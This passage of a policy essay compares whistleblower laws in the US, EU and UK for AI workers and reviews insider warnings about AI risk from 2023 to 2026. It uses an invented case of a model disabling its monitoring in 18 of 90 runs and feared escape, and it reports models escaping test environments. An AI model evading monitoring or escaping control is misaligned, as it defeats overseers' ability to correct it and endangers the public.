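Supporters of whistleblowers have had mixed reactions to the law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to inform workers of their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. One major set of amendments came on 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom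 signed the bill, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

Many of the people who might see a danger first, such as the engineer with the server, fall outside the narrow definition and have to rely on an older California law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 preserves this protection and extends it to violations of SB 53 itself. The engineer could therefore report that the company was ignoring its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If the model was dangerous even though the company had followed every rule, the engineer would have no such protection.

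California courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy, and the tester could also argue that SB 53 expresses such a policy. The company would answer that the legislature chose to protect disclosures to certain recipients and left out the public.

### New York and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does, but it contains no whistleblower protections.

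This matters less than it might seem, because New York already has an unusually broad law. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't need to work on safety, identify a broken law or expect 50 casualties. New York's law would cover the engineer who found the results by accident, even if California's didn't.

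Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but they can skip this step when the danger is imminent and serious. Courts can order reinstatement and lost pay, and add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

New York's section 740 protects disclosures to supervisors and public bodies, which include legislatures, courts, regulators and the police. Newspapers and social networks are not public bodies. A New York tester who wrote to her state senator would have a strong claim to protection, but she would probably have no claim if she posted the same letter online.

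### Article 15 of the EU directive

If the tester worked in the European Union, the law might protect the post itself. Article 15 of the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public after they report to an authority and it fails to take appropriate action by the deadline, which amounts to a last-resort condition. That wouldn't help her, because her bosses briefed Washington and she has reported to no European authority herself. Article 15 also protects people who go straight to the public about an imminent or manifest danger. That fits her case much better, because losing control of a model would be hard to reverse. She could also qualify if she reasonably believed that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably fail, for example because someone might destroy evidence or the authority was colluding with the wrongdoer. She needs reasonable grounds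 for thinking her information is true, so she would keep the protection if she made an honest mistake.

The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law in particular fields, so it doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaches no such law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, an AI worker had to connect the danger to an older law, such as one on product safety or privacy. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, but without legal protection, such a channel is of limited use to someone whose employer could guess who had used it.

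The change matters because the AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A company that knew its model was evading monitoring and did nothing might be breaking the law in Europe but not in most of America.

Even so, the company has a plausible defence. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the tester's model is unreleased. She could reply that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, as a recital to the act suggests. A court might accept either reading. Even if it rejected hers, she could be protected, because the directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a disclosure falls within its scope. A warning about the rival's model would be harder to defend, since the directive concerns organisations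 where the whistleblower has worked or which she has dealt with through her work.

If she qualifies and her employer dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. Contracts can't waive her rights, and she isn't liable for disclosing confidential information if she reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders. Workers rely on the national laws that implement it, and some go further. Ireland's law also covers dangers to anybody's health or safety, so a tester in Dublin, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices, might not need to identify a breach.

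### The United Kingdom's tests for wider disclosure

British law comes closest to covering the invented case. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of failure. One of these is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered." Nobody needs to have broken a law, and the failure doesn't have to be the employer's. It is the only law compared here that would clearly allow a warning about a rival's model.

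The word "likely" could still weaken the tester's case. In a 2003 case about a different kind of failure, an appeal tribunal read it as "more probable than not." If she puts the chance of an escape at 25%, the company will say an escape isn't likely. Her best reply is that a one-in-four chance of losing control of a dangerous model already endangers people.

It is easiest to qualify by telling the employer, and a little harder by telling an official regulator. To go to the press or the public, a worker must also:

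1. reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true;
2. not act for personal gain;
3. have already told the employer or a regulator, or reasonably fear retaliation for telling them, or, where there is no official regulator to tell, fear that the employer would conceal or destroy the evidence;
4. act reasonably in all the circumstances.

The tester probably meets the first three, since she reported the results to her managers. The fourth is less certain. A tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the danger was, what the company had done about it and whether she had followed its procedures. Her employer could argue that it had briefed a government and that waiting for an answer was reasonable. She could argue that two months of silence was long enough, because she thought people might have only six months.

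The act drops the third condition when the failure is "exceptionally serious", a phrase it doesn't define. Mass death would surely count. She would still have to act reasonably, and the tribunal would pay particular attention to whom she told. It might well ask why she posted publicly before trying a minister or a newspaper with lawyers.

To be protected under British law, a worker must also disclose information, meaning facts specific enough to show the danger. "Our model disabled its monitoring in 18 of 90 runs" would qualify, while "AI could kill everyone" might not. American law has roughly the opposite effect, because an employee is unlikely to be protected from dismissal either way but is more likely to be sued for a detailed post than for a vague one. People who want more specific warnings from American insiders are asking them to take a legal risk that British law would often reduce.

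Dismissing someone for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however short a time they have worked there, and compensation is uncapped. If the tester applied within seven days and seemed likely to win, a tribunal could order her pay to continue until the hearing. An agreement is also void to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, so the contract term that Google DeepMind's London staff have objected to couldn't lawfully stop one, though an employee might not know that.

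### What Congress has proposed

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest federal proposal. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger broke no law. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and employers couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration.

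In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals in late August.

Grassley's bill would protect the tester if she reported the danger to her employer, to federal regulators or law enforcement, or to Congress, but not if she warned the public. It would still be a big improvement for many people, because an employee who saw the danger would be protected if she went straight to a senator, even if she wasn't a covered employee under California's definition and hadn't found a broken law.

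Federal employees have relied on the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts have experience applying it. In judging whether a danger counts, they have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The tester's case is strong on timing and severity but weak on likelihood, since courts have declined to protect speculation.

US law protects federal employees who warn the press about a danger to the public, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe, and her agency dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law protected her warning about thin patrols on a busy parkway, and she returned to her job the next year, more than six years after losing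 it. It would be odd for the law to protect her warning but not that of an AI tester who tells a newspaper that a model is escaping human control. Congress could offer AI workers similar protection on the condition that they go public only as a last resort.

A federal law on government contractors may already protect some AI workers who report dangers, but it doesn't protect warnings to the public. It covers employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. Several frontier developers sell their models to the government, though an employer would probably argue that the danger must be connected to the government contract.

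A federal law could also remove protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a broadly worded override could leave Californian employees with fewer rights than they have now. The risk had fallen by early December, when Transformer reported that none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. None of the bills had become law.

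| Law | Who it covers | What danger | Telling whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
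| New York's Labor Law, section 740 (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Employer, authorities, and the public under Article 15 | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |
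| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff | Likely danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes, breaches of legal duties | Employer, regulators, and the public if the stricter tests are met | Uncapped compensation, sometimes continued pay until the hearing |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI workers; the defence-bill version explicitly adds contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of federal law | Employer, federal officials, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

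### Trade secrets, securities and classified information

The company could also sue the tester for revealing trade secrets, which might be worse for her than being dismissed. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That immunity doesn't cover her post, which was public and described a danger rather than a violation. She could argue that a failure rate isn't a trade secret, and a company might hesitate to tell a jury that it is. If she had published the method the model used to evade its monitor, the company would have a much stronger case, and she might also have helped somebody cause harm.

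The EU directive treats a disclosure that meets its conditions as lawful under trade secrets law. This considerably helps someone who needs to publish evidence, although they may reveal only what they reasonably think is necessary.

Securities law can help an insider who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before warning the public. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including a private company, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024, according to *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. If the tester's employer had told investors that its monitoring was reliable, she could report this as possible fraud, and might receive between 10% and 30% of the penalties if they exceeded $1 million. But the strongest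 protection against retaliation comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If she posted her warning first and the company dismissed her before she reported to the SEC, she would not have that protection.

She could also face insider trading charges if she sold her own shares the day before her post, and critics could easily say she was motivated by money.

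A company that warns the public itself doesn't need whistleblower protection, and it can publish its own secrets. It must avoid misleading investors, and its lawyers would worry about any dramatic statement during a share offering. But securities law doesn't forbid a company to tell the truth about a serious risk, and may well require it to. A company therefore faces much lower legal obstacles to warning the public than its staff do, which is one reason to put the duty to warn on the company first.

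The ban on disclosing classified information is the hardest limit to get around. Someone who publishes classified defence information can go to prison under the Espionage Act, and American courts haven't accepted the public interest as a defence. British law doesn't protect a worker whose disclosure is itself a crime, and the EU directive doesn't change the rules on classified information. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. An employee who works on classified projects can usually go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but those may be part of the government that isn't acting.

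If governments start treating advanced models as weapons, they will probably classify more of the evidence about them. Staff would then lose much of their freedom to warn the public just as the models became more dangerous.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around 1 October 2026, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has punished someone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

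OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons.

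The researchers dispute this. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said that he was told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
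- Wang said that the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In his view, OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

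In the following weeks, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

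Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a person's motives. OpenAI had just had an engineer arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, and a company in that position will naturally worry about such messages. But plenty of people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and someone who feared retaliation would also have a good reason to use it.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Such a letter can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, can't compel an answer. No court had ruled on either side's account by the end of October.

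The case would be difficult under SB 53 even if the researchers' account is accurate. People who investigate safety incidents are probably covered employees, and the law would protect them if they had told their managers or the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law would not protect an employee for telling an evaluator such as METR or Redwood Research about such a danger, even if the company had hired the evaluator to look for it.

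None of this proves that OpenAI retaliated. It may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it says it was protecting, or it may have used a minor breach of the rules as an excuse. The case is also weak evidence of how a company would treat an employee who warned the public, because none of the three claims to have done so before losing their job, and they deny leaking to the press.

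Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI's president had signed an accord two days earlier that committed companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI has not accepted that description of its reasons. But Korbak and Balesni both say they were told that their contact with outsiders was the problem, and a colleague who believes them will be more cautious when an evaluator next asks a question. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

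In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this difficulty alone discourages remaining employees from raising concerns.

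Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. California could add approved outside evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients, so that staff could tell them about a catastrophic danger without working out whether the conversation was part of their job. Companies could give anyone who deals with evaluators written rules about what they may share. When a company dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling information, it could let an independent lawyer review the evidence and, if the researcher consents, publish a short finding.

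## What happened after insiders' warnings, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who might lose a job by warning the public will want to know whether warnings achieve anything. Insiders have given at least five prominent warnings since 2023, and each is a rough natural experiment. The warnings had different consequences for the speakers and reached very different numbers of people. None of the speakers claimed that one particular model was about to escape, as the leaders in the invented case believe, so a warning like that may have more effect than these did.

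A warning can attract attention, prompt statements from officials and executives, or lead to binding rules. These results are easy to confuse because the first two often occur together and look like progress towards the third.

### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Hinton told *The New York Times* he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. He was 75 and one of the most admired scientists in his field, so he had less to lose by leaving than most people who might have followed him.

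On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The statement contained no evidence and no specific requests, which is probably why so many people could agree to it.

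In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined in September, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October Biden signed an executive order that made some reporting compulsory, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress passed no law on frontier models.

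The warnings may have contributed to this. But ChatGPT was only six months old when the statement came out, and the government had many other reasons to take an interest in AI.

### Jan Leike

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He posted that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Lichtenberg reports that the post drew 6.1 million views. Leike's claim was narrower than Hinton's because it criticized one company's priorities. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month, and much of the public took the departures for more of the company's boardroom drama.

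Leike's warning doesn't seem to have damaged his career. Anthropic hired him, and thezvi lists him among the senior Anthropic staff who signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

The clearest changes in the following weeks were at OpenAI, which gave up its secret exit agreements after journalists exposed them. California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Its sponsor had introduced the bill in February, three months before Leike resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it.

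### Mrinank Sharma and the pacing letter

When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril." His letter drew about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Some journalists complained that it was vague, and no prominent politician seems to have taken it up.

The employees' letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, was a very different kind of warning. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down if necessary. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release. thezvi relays an earlier count, which used LinkedIn's figures for each company's staff:

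| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among the most influential people, since the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies also endorsed the letter, so their staff risked very little by signing. Officials could therefore learn little from a signature about any individual's sincerity, but they could learn that the fear had reached the industry's leaders.

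Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed", and Soares replied that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once. thezvi accepts that the wording was soft but thinks it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. In the six weeks after the letter, the government did not commit to building the tools. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that on 8 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

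### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic that same day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He explained his decision in a series of posts on X, and Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, sets out his main claims:

- Neither company is acting responsibly, because both are racing towards superintelligence that can improve itself.
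- AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".
- The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives tone this down in public.
- Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel trapped, because they expect less careful developers to take their place if they slow down.
- Avoiding a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

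Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed, but his forecast is much harder to check. His charge of irresponsibility was against the race itself, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

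He left Anthropic after four months without any equity in the company, because employees have to stay for six months before it vests. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so a sceptic could say that he still had a stake in the industry's success, though a ban on improving models would presumably have made that equity worth less.

Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly, some the same night. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10%, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. Axios reported that he added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Joe Benton, another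 safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

The colleagues agreed most clearly that people inside the company really are afraid, which outsiders had often doubted. They did not confirm everything, however. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was acting irresponsibly.

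On 9 September, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported over 115 million views for the resignation post the same day, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million on 13 September. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. Even so, Coxon drew at least 100 times as many views as Sharma in about the same time, and nearly 28 times as many as Leike.

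### Three months of official words

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

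The companies' leaders soon went further than they had in July. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. He also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with Amodei. On 14 September, Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that the call was gaining support from other company leaders. According to Carson's *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026), Amodei and Altman also agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This was one of the month's few concrete promises, and Anthropic had begun to keep it by October.

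President Trump was unimpressed at first. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Fifteen days later he invited the companies' leaders to the White House to sign an accord with him. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised to:

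- introduce "robust internal controls";
- hire an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work;
- set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). Trump had called the danger a hoax three weeks earlier, so this was a real change in official language, but the task force does not oblige companies to do anything.

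The midterm elections in November gave supporters of regulation more hope. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said members of the new Congress had shown that they wanted strict rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto.

Company leaders then asked for rules again. In November, Amodei's second essay on pacing proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said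 they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, had warned in September against taking such statements at face value. He said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Both accounts could be true, since a company may sincerely want a general slowdown and still oppose particular rules.

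By early December, Congress had enacted none of this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills waiting in committee and legislators planning for the session that starts in January.

### Did public opinion move?

Pollsters often asked about AI that autumn, but they seldom repeated a question from before Coxon resigned. One exception was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reported on 30 September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence against a large shift in opinion, although people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

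Polls about extinction itself are hard to compare because the answers depend so much on the wording. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). About eight months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. Fear can hardly have halved in that time, so most of the gap probably comes from the different questions and samples. On 16 September, Common Dreams reported a poll in which 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity. On 30 September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but neither poll shows that fear had risen since August.

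In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Concern was already rising during 2025, but the increase since 2023 has been very uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard from Hinton, and many of them from Coxon. If the warnings were persuading people mainly through their content, concern would probably have risen in both groups. Liberals' growing hostility to technology companies, or to a president who champions AI, may explain more of the rise.

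Coxon may have changed how much people cared rather than what they believed. Jain found that only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. In November, Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. But Sanders is not neutral, since he wants a ban on superintelligence, and data centres and jobs were campaign issues too. Asking Jain's question again would be a much better test of whether voters had come to care more.

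Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. They also distrusted the people asking for a slowdown, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who raises an alarm therefore faces distrust that a departing researcher may not face.

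### Why Coxon reached so many people

Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had been saying much the same thing since 2023. So the argument alone can't explain why Coxon got 169 million views.

Serving colleagues' agreement with Coxon is a plausible reason for the political response. When Leike resigned, OpenAI could treat the criticism as one unhappy employee's opinion. Anthropic could not easily do the same after the head of its alignment science team had called Coxon correct. But more than a thousand serving employees supported the pacing letter, and it drew a much weaker political response. Perhaps people respond more when colleagues confirm a blunt claim about death than when they endorse a careful claim about policy tools.

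Recent events must also have helped. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had escaped test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers. Five days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a "generational leap" towards artificial general intelligence. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Sharma had warned of peril in February, before these announcements, when readers still had to imagine a machine that could do such things.

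Lichtenberg gives considerable weight to data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. On this view, people who were already angry about electricity bills were ready to believe the worst about the companies responsible. This would explain why Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, got so little attention.

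The July letter is the best test of both explanations. It came six weeks before Coxon resigned, after OpenAI's break-in and when data centres were already unpopular. These conditions may have been necessary for Coxon's success, but they can't have been sufficient, because the letter didn't have the same success. The letter didn't come from someone who had just given something up, and it never used the word "extinction". The unvested equity can't have started the surge, though, because Axios revealed it only after the post had passed 100 million views.

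Luck may explain much of the rest. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. A small accident, such as which popular account shares a post in the first hour, can decide whether a cascade starts.

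Lichtenberg also describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people copy others because they reasonably assume that others know something. The resulting agreement can be weak evidence for the claim, as a simple model shows. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person privately gets a hint that is right 60% of the time. People announce their views one after another, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint.

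If the first two people both say the claim is true, the third should agree, whatever their own hint is. Each earlier opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to 2.25 to 1, and a contrary hint only reduces them to 1.5 to 1 in favour. The fourth person then faces the same choice, as does everyone after them, so everyone from the third person on copies the first two.

For a true claim, the chance that the first two people are both right is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they disagree, the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up right with a probability of 36/(36 + 16), or about 69%. That is only slightly better than one person's 60%, even if a hundred million people eventually agree.

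Real people don't behave as neatly as the model assumes, and most people who saw the posts never said whether they agreed. But the model still helps in judging which agreement to take seriously. Hubinger and Marks had their own evidence from inside Anthropic, so their support should count for much more than millions of reposts. It should count for somewhat less than two fully independent opinions, because they work at the same company, read the same internal reports and have probably influenced each other for years.

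The weakness of the cascade explanation is that it fits almost any outcome. It would have worked just as well if Sharma had gone viral and Coxon hadn't. It is better treated as a warning against reading too much into view counts than as an account of what happened in September.

### Sequence and cause

The following table separates the attention each warning received from what officials and companies said and from what became binding.

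| Warning | Cost to the speakers | Attention | Official and company words | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and the extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton's job; almost nothing for most signatories | Wide news coverage, no comparable count | Voluntary commitments from 15 companies | Executive order in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Leike, May 2024 | A job, though Anthropic hired him | 6.1 million views | OpenAI dropped its exit agreements after press reports | None; Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
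| Sharma, February 2026 | A job | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Very few | None |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Very little | 1,224 signatures in about a day | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | A job and unvested equity | 169 million views in five days | Senators' statements, calls for a slowdown, an accord, a task force | No federal law by early December |

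The same events may have alarmed both the insiders and the officials, so the table is consistent with the warnings having had hardly any effect. It therefore doesn't establish that attention produces official statements but not laws.

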